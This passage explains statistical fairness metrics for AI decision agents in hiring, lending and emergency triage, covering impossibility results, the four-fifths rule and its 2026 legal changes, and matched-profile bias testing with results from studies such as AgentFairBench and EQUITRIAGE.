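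Equal true-positive rates come closer to what most people mean by a fair chance. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this condition equal opportunity, and uses "equalized odds" for the stricter condition in which false-positive rates also match. Precision, or positive predictive value, matters more to the recruiter, who wants invited candidates to be equally likely to be qualified, whatever group they belong to.

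*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork and colleagues, 2012) introduced individual fairness. In the formula, M(x) is the agent's result for person x, or the distribution of results if it varies from run to run. D is the distance between two results, and d is the distance between two people for the purposes of the task. Mohammed's and Matthew's files are identical apart from the name, so d should be zero and their scores should match. Real applicants differ in more than their names, so somebody has to choose d. Whether nine years in a family grocery is close to nine years at a rival chain is a judgement about the job that data can't settle.

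"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, taking into account everything in their life that would have been different as a result. Replacing "Mohammed" with "Matthew" on a CV and counting how often the decision changes (the flip rate) tests only part of this. If other employers have turned Mohammed away because of his name, he would also have had a different employment history as Matthew. Working out that history requires a causal model of the labour market, and careful economists could easily disagree about the model.

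### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each send the chain 1,000 applications. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 200. The agent's true-positive rate and precision are both 0.8 in each group, so it treats the groups alike on those two measures.

In group A, the agent selects 400 of the 500 qualified applicants, or 80%. They make up 80% of everyone it selects from the group, so it also selects 100 of the 500 unqualified applicants, a false-positive rate of 0.20. In group B, it selects 160 qualified applicants and 40 of the 800 unqualified ones, a false-positive rate of 0.05. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.4, half the 0.8 threshold below which US agencies have traditionally suspected adverse impact.

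The same relationship holds for any numbers. By the definition of precision, FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. In a group of N people, TP is TPR × p × N, and there are (1 − p) × N unqualified people. Dividing the false positives by the unqualified people gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The selection rate is p × TPR/PPV. If TPR and PPV are the same in both groups, the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and making the agent more accurate wouldn't change it.

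The table shows what would happen to group B if the chain required a different kind of equality and group A's results stayed the same.

| What the chain equalises | Number selected from B | TPR in B | FPR in B | PPV in B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rates and precision | 200 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| True-positive and false-positive rates | 320 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
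| Selection rates | 500 | at most 1.00 | at least 0.375 | at most 0.40 | 1.00 |

The second row is hard to recommend because the agent has to select 120 more unqualified people from group B without selecting any additional qualified people. In the third row, every qualified member of B could get an interview, but so would at least 300 people who can't do the job. Lowering the cut-off for group B, the obvious way to reach the third row, is also legally risky. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, and a court might well treat the agent's score as such a test.

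### The impossibility results

This conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a statistical score, not a language model, that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black people had received a higher-risk rating, against about 23% of white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that people with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. ProPublica was comparing false-positive rates and Northpointe was comparing precision, and both were broadly right about the figures.

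Chouldechova (2017) used the formula above to explain why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If a yes-or-no decision has the same precision in two groups with different base rates, its true-positive rate and false-positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups, except in two extreme cases. If precision is exactly 1, nobody unqualified gets through and both groups' false-positive rates are zero. If the true-positive rate is zero, nobody qualified gets through.

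Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The first is calibration within each group, which means, for example, that 70% of the people who score 70 out of 100 are qualified in both group A and group B. The other two are that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

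To prove this, let x be the average score of qualified people and y the average score of unqualified people, with scores written as fractions. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. Rearranged, this is p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Since x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. This result also rules out Chouldechova's first exception. An agent that never selects an unqualified person but misses some qualified ones is not a perfect predictor, so it still breaks one of the three conditions when base rates differ.

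Neither result depends on how anyone builds the software. A panel of experienced human recruiters would face exactly the same arithmetic.

### Responses to the conflict

One response is to choose the metric according to which error does more harm. For a defendant, the serious mistake is a false positive, because a wrong high-risk rating may keep a harmless person in jail. For a job applicant, it is a false negative, which denies a good manager an interview, so equal true-positive rates are the natural choice. False negatives are also the serious mistake when a clinic's agent decides who sees a doctor today. Credit is harder, because a borrower can be harmed by a wrong refusal or by a loan they can't repay. Choosing by harm is probably the most useful response, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. The chain is harmed by bad managers and Mohammed by a wrong refusal, so they will prefer different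 metrics for the same decision.

Another response is to accept approximate parity. If the base rates were 50% and 45% rather than 50% and 20%, an agent with a true-positive rate and precision of 0.8 would have false-positive rates of 0.20 and about 0.16, and an impact ratio of 0.9. Few people would consider differences that small a serious problem. Greater accuracy also helps. With the original base rates, raising both the true-positive rate and precision from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the gap in false-positive rates from 15 percentage points to less than four. But Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that all three of their conditions can nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. When the groups differ as much as A and B do, the chain still has to choose which fairness metric to prioritize.

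The base rates may also be wrong. Somebody decided that 500 people in group A and 200 in group B were qualified, perhaps by looking at which past applicants got good reviews from their managers. Suppose the managers were unfair, and 300 people in group B were qualified, of whom the labels missed 100. Suppose also that the agent, having learned from similar labels, selected only 20 of those 100. With the 160 it selected from the 200 labeled as qualified, it selected 180 of the 300. The chain would measure a true-positive rate of 0.8 for group B, but the real rate would be 0.6. An auditor would report equal true-positive rates for the two groups, even though qualified members of group B were much less likely to get an interview than those of group A.

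This objection is strong in hiring, where "qualified" usually means that someone approved of a similar person before. It is weaker where the outcome depends little on anyone's opinion, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, though a hospital may test some patients less often and so find fewer cases among them. Even if the objection holds, the true base rates may still differ. If fewer members of group B have managed a store because rival chains rarely promoted them, the difference in experience is real, and the remedy may be training or wider recruitment.

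### How pooling hides a disparity

All of these metrics also depend on which decisions are counted together. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the agent selects 50% of A and 30% of B. For the second, it selects 30% of A and 50% of B. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. Across both jobs, the agent selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.

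Pooling can also create a disparity that no single job has. If an employer selects 60% of each group's applicants for one job and 20% for another, both jobs have an impact ratio of 1. But if 80% of group A apply for the first job, 80% of group B apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54. The supermarket could look discriminatory only because more women applied for the job with the most competition. A supplier with hundreds of customers could see either effect, and it usually has the most data.

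*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this in practice. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The company's software was not a language-model agent. Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. An applicant who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend". The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

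In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then counted each position separately. They recorded adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also statistically significant. For the second part they used

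z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and q is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups really had the same chance, z would be further than 1.96 from zero about one time in twenty. Hundreds of positions would produce many such accidents, so the researchers raised the threshold to limit the expected share of false alarms among the positions they flagged to 5%.

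Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against them. Those positions attracted about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, more than a quarter of the total. For Asian applicants, the figures were 47 of 883 positions and about 115,000 applications. If the affected groups had been selected at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, the models would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people. Grouping positions by type of occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering, a category of about ten positions, still had ratios below 0.8.

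This happened even though the games include no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. One possible reason is that a developer can equalise selection rates only among the people in its test data, who may differ from the applicants for a particular job.

The figures have two weaknesses. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers reasonably expect that they missed some affected positions. They also had the recommendations but not the final hiring decisions, so they treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. That assumption is fair for positions with an average of 2,400 applications, but some employers may have considered applicants who were not recommended.

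They mainly recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. Official guidance on New York City's audit law allows an auditor to use data that a supplier has gathered from several employers, and doesn't address how this differs from measuring each position separately.

### Repeated rejection

Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. Among applicants to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of people, the overall average, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. The researchers' own baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

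A few of these people were assessed by the same model twice, because 42 models served more than one employer. More often, the models were different but used the same evidence. Applicants could play the games only once in 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications for almost a year.

It is less clear how much of the excess comes from employers sharing a single supplier. The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, but some people are better candidates than others. Even if every employer judged applicants separately and well, many would reject the same weak candidates. The researchers reply with data from an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US employers. Rejections there closely matched the independent baseline. But Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed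 the differences between candidates that would make rejections cluster. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared supplier from ordinary differences in suitability.

A simulation gives better evidence on what applicants can do about it. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and obtained results for 939 applicants. Everyone passed at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to the kinds of positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. So a person whom the models reject repeatedly is still employable, but has to apply much more widely than they would expect. Language models may well cause the same problem, since Bone and colleagues found that post-training made ten of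 them agree more often on whom to exclude.

An impact ratio doesn't show whether different employers reject the same applicants. Two employers could each select 50% of every group and both reject the same half of the applicants.

### Small groups and combined groups

A single store in the chain will often have too few applicants for its figures to be reliable. If its agent selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B, the impact ratio is exactly 0.8. One more rejection in group B lowers the ratio to 0.6, but z is then only about 1.2, so the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.9 and a z of about 7. This difference passes the four-fifths rule, but it is almost certainly real, and group B gets 500 fewer interviews than group A.

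The impact ratio can also mislead when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. If a bank's agent approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, although the second group is refused five times as often. If a selective employer takes 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.5, although the rates differ by one percentage point. Readers therefore also need the selection rates and numbers of applicants, which take little space to report.

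Even within a single job, pooling can hide disparities between combined groups, which researchers call intersections. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the agent selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but white women and Black men are selected a third less often than the other two groups.

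Checking every combination would catch this, but two sexes, five racial groups and two age bands make twenty groups, and the smallest may contain only a handful of people even among 4,000 applicants. Twenty tests will also produce about one false alarm on average if each has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. The chain can combine several months of data, but if it changed the agent's instructions in that time, it would be averaging two different systems. It can also test the agent on invented applications, which it can produce in any number for any group.

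### When nobody knows who was qualified

The chain never learns how the applicants it turned down would have managed a store, just as a bank learns who defaults only among the people it lent to. Calculating true-positive and false-positive rates requires that information. Precision requires outcomes only for the applicants the agent selected, but the chain hires a small part of that group and learns nothing about the rest. The hospital that uses a sorting agent learns slightly more, because patients who are sent home sometimes come back.

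The chain could partly remedy this by interviewing a hundred randomly chosen applicants who scored below 72, or by asking experienced store managers to grade a sample of files without seeing the names or the agent's scores. Either method would estimate how many good candidates the agent misses in each group, but without measuring actual performance, and the graders may share the agent's biases. Both methods are still much better than using the agent's past decisions as the standard, which would make the agent look almost perfect.

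The impact ratio probably dominates official audits mainly because it doesn't require information about who was qualified. But data can still be missing, because many applicants decline to state their race. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and did not guess applicants' race, but auditors who guess it from names will make mistakes.

### Tasks where equal treatment is the wrong aim

Under all the metrics so far, a difference between groups is a warning sign, but some differences are correct, as with the clinic's question about pregnancy. US law also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, so an agent that refuses everyone extra time in an assessment may break the law by treating everyone alike.

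In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested whether language models can tell when to treat groups differently and when to treat them the same. They wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, covering both cases. One example concerns the US military draft, which applies only to men. The researchers measured how often a model made a distinction when it should, and how often the distinctions it made were appropriate. The second measure is necessary because a model that always distinguished between groups would score perfectly on the first.

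Across ten models, this ability was separate from what ordinary fairness tests measure. Models that did very well on those tests could still do badly here, and some common methods for reducing bias made their performance worse. Telling a model to avoid bias may simply lead it to ignore group membership, which could help Mohammed but harm a patient whose group membership is medically relevant.

Wang and colleagues separated questions of fact from questions of value. The draft question has a right answer that anyone can look up. Value questions concern, for example, whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another, and a low score on them may mean only that the model's answers differ from the researchers' values. Deployers should therefore write down which differences the task requires before testing, because afterwards they will already know which answer would be convenient.

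### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, adopted the Guidelines with three other parts of the government. Under them, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

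The rule applies only "generally", so a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally validate it with a formal study showing that it predicts or reflects job performance. The rule has therefore always been a way for agencies to decide which procedures to examine. It does not define discrimination, and a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee safety.

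The EEOC guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but expressly exclude age and disability, so they don't formally apply to the age claim in Mobley's case. Under the guidelines, agencies will not usually examine the parts of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. An agent's mistakes could therefore go unnoticed if recruiters correct them later on.

In May 2023 the EEOC issued *Select Issues*, technical assistance on assessing adverse impact in software, algorithms and AI used to select workers. Federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact. In December 2025, after the April 2025 executive order, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For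 Discrimination Cases*.

The most important document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, wrote it at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. On 9 June 2026 it concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It argues mainly that employers will respond to this liability by making decisions based on race. New Haven, for example, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination.

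The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. On its reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A Justice Department press release gives aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores as examples of what employers could use.

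The worry about pressure on employers is serious, because the quickest way to raise the impact ratio in the worked example was to apply a lower standard to group B. But a presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with the statute's history. The statute makes the employer prove business necessity, a burden Congress put on employers in 1991 after the Supreme Court had placed it on workers. An applicant who cannot inspect the agent would also find it very difficult to prove that a better alternative exists.

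Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued its 2023 document, defends the older reading. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. She points out that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. An employer who can't explain its rejections might struggle to pass even the Justice Department's lenient test, although it could reply that the scores predict performance whether or not anyone understands them.

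The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Private and state-law claims also remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The opinion does not cover age discrimination, so it doesn't affect the collective action against Workday either.

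Agencies have nevertheless acted on it. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules. The change took effect on 31 July, but federal agencies must still use job-related procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection standards in the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, and that liability for disparate impact under Title VII stays in place. The agency's published agenda had projected the change would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The agenda also stated that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

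The commissioners voted on the same day, by the same margin, to end a requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex every year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The EEOC had used those reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

The supermarket's agent would probably have failed the old test. If 19.1% of applicants like Matthew reach the cut-off and 10.6% of applicants like Mohammed do, the impact ratio is 0.55. A federal agency is now unlikely to pursue such a disparity, but an applicant could still sue, and a court could consider the ratio as evidence alongside tests of statistical significance. Employers are unsure whether to keep testing for this kind of bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). If the chain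 stops testing, it may not learn its ratio until an expert for the plaintiffs calculates it.

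## Testing an agent's decisions with matched profiles

The supermarket chain can test for bias without waiting for real applicants by submitting copies of an invented application under different names and checking whether the agent treats them differently. Economists developed this method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with invented CVs under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. The CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. An agent that starts each application afresh won't notice repeated CVs, as a human employer soon would, so a tester can send it as many copies as are needed for a statistically reliable result.

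In *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the method to hiring, lending and medical triage. They collected their first data in June 2026 and added more in August. Their paper is especially useful because they explain how they mistook noise for bias in their first draft.

### The procedure

1. Choose the decision and the groups. It helps to record a score as well as a yes or no, because a bias in the scores can leave the decisions unchanged when nearly everyone passes. AgentFairBench asks for both and compares six groups: white, Black and Hispanic men and women.
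2. Write profiles that contain no clue to any group. Morla and colleagues left out pronouns, ages, locations, and any school or employer that might suggest race. They made borderline cases the largest category, because a small bias rarely changes the result for an outstanding or hopeless candidate.
3. Choose one cue, usually the name, and make a copy of each profile for each group. The copies form a matched set. AgentFairBench has five names per group, so no single name decides the result.
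4. Set the number of profiles and the pass threshold before running anything. Otherwise it is tempting to stop testing as soon as the results look good.
5. Run the complete agent on every copy, with the instructions, documents and tools that it will have in use. Each copy needs its own session, so that the agent cannot compare them.
6. Submit each copy at least twice. The differences between identical submissions give the noise floor.
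7. Calculate the flip rate and the average score gap for each group, and record which group each difference favours.
8. Test whether the differences are larger, or more consistent, than noise alone would produce.
9. Correct for the number of tests.

A college affiliation can also serve as the cue to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. They paired each of two historically Black colleges with another college in the same city, Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta, so that location and academic standing would differ as little as possible. The match can't be perfect, because any two colleges differ in more than the race of their students.

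### Flips and noise

The flip rate for a group is the share of matched sets in which the agent's decision for that group differs from its decision for the comparison group. AgentFairBench uses two comparison groups, white men and the group with the highest selection rate.

A flip can happen by chance, without any bias. If an agent accepts a candidate half the time, two identical submissions will get different decisions half the time, whatever name is on them. In general, if the agent accepts with probability π, two submissions will get different decisions with probability 2π(1 − π), which is 18% when π is 0.9.

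Language models vary in this way because they choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even a temperature of zero doesn't remove all the variation. When Morla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at zero, it repeated its score on 97.3% of identical submissions. Anthropic's Haiku, whose temperature they couldn't set, repeated its score on 34.8%, and the score moved by 3.45 points on average. If the chain's agent behaved like Haiku, a single pair of scores such as Mohammed's 71 and Matthew's 74 would not be evidence of bias.

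### Why six groups look biased when they are not

In their first draft, Morla and colleagues subtracted the lowest of the six scores in each matched set from the highest and averaged the differences over all the sets. They estimated the noise floor by submitting the same profile twice and taking the difference between the two scores. The average spread across the six groups was about 2.4 times the noise floor, and they reported a substantial disparity.

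The comparison was unfair because a set of six numbers nearly always has a wider range than a set of two. Two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by about 4.1.

The size of the effect follows from a short argument. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is x or less. A value x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all of them are at or below x, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all of them are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up over every possible x gives the expected spread:

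E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. Even with no bias, the spread across six groups will therefore average 2.25 times the difference between two runs, which accounts for almost all of the 2.4 in the first draft.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Some testers count the share of matched sets in which the six decisions are not all the same. If an agent says yes to a weak candidate 10% of the time, six decisions will differ 47% of the time and two decisions 18% of the time.

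To make the comparison fair, Morla and colleagues now build the noise floor from six draws of the variation they saw between identical submissions. They scale the draws separately for each profile because some profiles produce steadier scores than others. A ratio of one between the observed spread and the noise floor then means that noise alone would produce a spread of that size.

### Shuffling the names

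A corrected ratio still can't show whether the same group keeps coming last, so Morla and colleagues added a second test. If names make no difference, the six scores in a matched set could have gone to the six groups in any order. Morla and colleagues therefore shuffled the group labels within each set, recalculated every group's average score, and noted the gap between the highest and lowest averages, repeating this 10,000 times for each test. If 50 of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be 51/10,001, or about 0.005.

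The shuffling has to stay within each set. Most of the variation in scores comes from some candidates being much stronger than others, and shuffling across sets would add those differences to the noise and hide a small bias.

The test also has to use the group averages. Shuffling the labels on six scores doesn't change which score is highest or lowest, so the average spread would be the same after every shuffle and the p-value would always be 1. The method doesn't assume that the noise follows any particular distribution, which helps because language models' scores tend to cluster on a few round numbers.

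### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the prompt, a model had to decide directly, reason first, act out a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it wanted more information. Another version of the prompt added a sentence as long as the request to reason, to check whether extra length alone changed the results.

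This gave 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt to test, enough to expect one or two false alarms at the usual 5% level. To limit these, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/34, the second with 0.05 × 2/34, and so on. Four combinations were statistically significant under this method, all of them in hiring.

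| Model | Prompt | Six-group spread, in points | Spread divided by noise | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Decide directly | 5.62 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decide directly | 2.02 | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable | Simulated discussion | 4.21 | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet | Simulated discussion | 5.06 | 0.90 | 0.042 |

Across the four cases, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages ranged from 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. None of these gaps is larger than noise would produce, but the order of the groups is so consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation. Names associated with white men scored lowest in all four.

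The number of combinations that pass depends somewhat on the method. Six would have passed under the researchers' original plan, which would have counted some overlapping data twice, and only three under a stricter correction. Two of Haiku's results fell just short of significance. White men again scored lowest in one, but Black men scored lowest in the other, with a gap of 4.54 points.

The evidence that white men in particular do worst is weaker than the evidence that the order is not random. The researchers wrote half of the 24 hiring profiles after collecting their first results, and white men came last in both halves. They give this a p-value of 0.028 (one-sixth squared), which is the chance that one particular group would come last twice if the order were random. But nobody had named white men in advance, so the relevant figure is the chance that the same group would come last twice,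 whichever group it was, and that is one in six.

When Sonnet decided directly, the gap also appeared in its decisions. It advanced white men in 24 of 48 runs and Black women in 31 of 48, an impact ratio of 0.77, which would fail the four-fifths rule. However, the difference is only seven decisions, too few to support a strong conclusion.

Two other combinations, both with Llama, had spreads clearly above the noise, with ratios of 1.89 and 2.40, but no consistent order. The researchers interpret this as scatter and warn that Llama's noise was too small and uneven for a reliable comparison. If the spreads are real, Llama responds to particular names in particular files, which would be unfair to those people even though it would not disadvantage any group as a whole.

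The ratio was reliably below one in eleven combinations. It should be about one when there is no bias, so the corrected noise floor is probably a little too high, at least on the five-point scales used in most of these cases. A small bias in lending or triage might therefore not have shown up in the ratio, though the shuffling test, which doesn't use the floor, detected none there either.

### What AgentFairBench leaves out

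Every decision in AgentFairBench is a single call to a language model, so the benchmark doesn't test an agent like the supermarket's hiring agent. It can't detect bias that enters through retrieved documents, memory or search results. In the simulated discussion, one model writes both parts in one reply. When a model's reply requests more information, such as a reference check, no tool runs and the model has to decide without it. Haiku's replies included such requests for between 8% and 17% of hiring candidates, depending on the group, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. The benchmark also had little chance of finding flips where nearly everyone got the same answer, as with the borderline loans, 93.8% of which Haiku approved.

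The names are also a problem because they suggest more than race and sex. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate all thirty names with no profile attached. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also rated the Black names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings and the white names in none. They assumed 95% of the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. A model that marks down Lakisha Washington may be responding to her race, her supposed class, or both. This ambiguity matters less to the chain than to a researcher, since the applicant loses the interview either way, but a lawyer defending the chain would raise it.

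The names of white men were also among the harder ones for the volunteers to pronounce, and people sometimes judge an awkward name less favourably. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, including Geoffrey Schroeder, the hardest name, white men still came last in three of the four positive results. This is weak evidence against pronunciation as the cause.

### Sample size and the pass threshold

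A small test can miss a real bias, so a result of "no significant difference" means little unless readers know how large a bias the test could have detected. With 24 matched sets and two submissions of each copy, AgentFairBench has a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations against one group, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 sets with three submissions, which raises the chance of detecting the smaller shift to 97%. For six groups, this takes 648 runs. Fifty sets with two submissions would detect that shift as reliably in 600 runs, but the third submission gives a better estimate of the noise.

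The chain should base the number of matched sets on the harm it wants to prevent. A three-point shift cut the share of applicants who reach the cut-off from 19% to 11%. If the agent's noise has a standard deviation of four points, that shift is about 0.75 standard deviations, and 24 sets would probably be enough to detect it. If the chain won't accept a shift of more than one point, it needs about 200 sets, because halving the shift quadruples the number required.

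If an agent passes whenever the test finds no statistically significant gap between groups, the easiest way to pass is to test very few profiles. A better rule would require the whole confidence interval for each group's gap to lie within the limit, so that a small test fails when its interval is too wide to rule out a harmful bias.

A fixed flip rate is a poor threshold, as a large study of emergency triage shows. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took records of real visits to a Boston emergency department and gave each patient an invented first name. They then copied each record, changing the patient's sex and using a matching name, to produce 9,346 pairs. Five models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. Before running any model, the researchers decided that a flip rate below 5% would count as chance and one above 15% as systematic bias. All five models exceeded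 5%, and the researchers concluded that they all respond to the patient's sex.

The researchers also ran every record with the name, age and sex removed. They did this to test a remedy, but it also gives a rough measure of noise, because the two copies in each pair are then identical.

| Model | Flip rate, full records | Flip rate, identical records | Women rated less urgent for each man rated less urgent |
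|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano flipped their decisions clearly more often than they did on identical records. The comparison is rough because a model may be less consistent when it doesn't know the patient's age, which could explain Nemotron's 63.5%. Young and Matthews repeated identical full records only for Gemini, and 2 of 499 pairs differed. A 5% threshold was uninformative for Mistral and Nemotron because it was below the noise.

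DeepSeek showed the strongest bias in the study, but its flip rate alone would not have revealed it. It flipped no more often when comparing a man and a woman than when comparing identical records. However, it rated the woman as less urgent in about 765 of its roughly 1,120 flips and the man in about 355. With identical records, the flips split evenly.

DeepSeek's ratings would also have passed a check against what happened to the patients. Among patients with the same rating, the percentages of women and men admitted to hospital never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points.

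The bias was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. A matched-profile test assumes that the cue, here the patient's sex, should make no difference. That is harder to assume here than in most hiring tests, because heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age, so a doctor might defend a small difference. But doctors have often missed heart attacks in women, and a model trained on their writing could repeat the mistake. Young and Matthews didn't establish which rating in a pair was right. Before testing, a hospital would need its clinicians to decide for which complaints a patient's sex should affect the urgency rating.

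### Other cues and other groups

A test that varies only first names can miss biases that other cues would reveal. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models assess call-centre workers by answering yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real transcripts, such as whether the worker had acknowledged the customer's concern. When the researchers changed only the worker's name to suggest another ethnicity, 6.0% of the answers flipped. When they also added a few words of another language or dialect, such as "gracias", 9.7% flipped.

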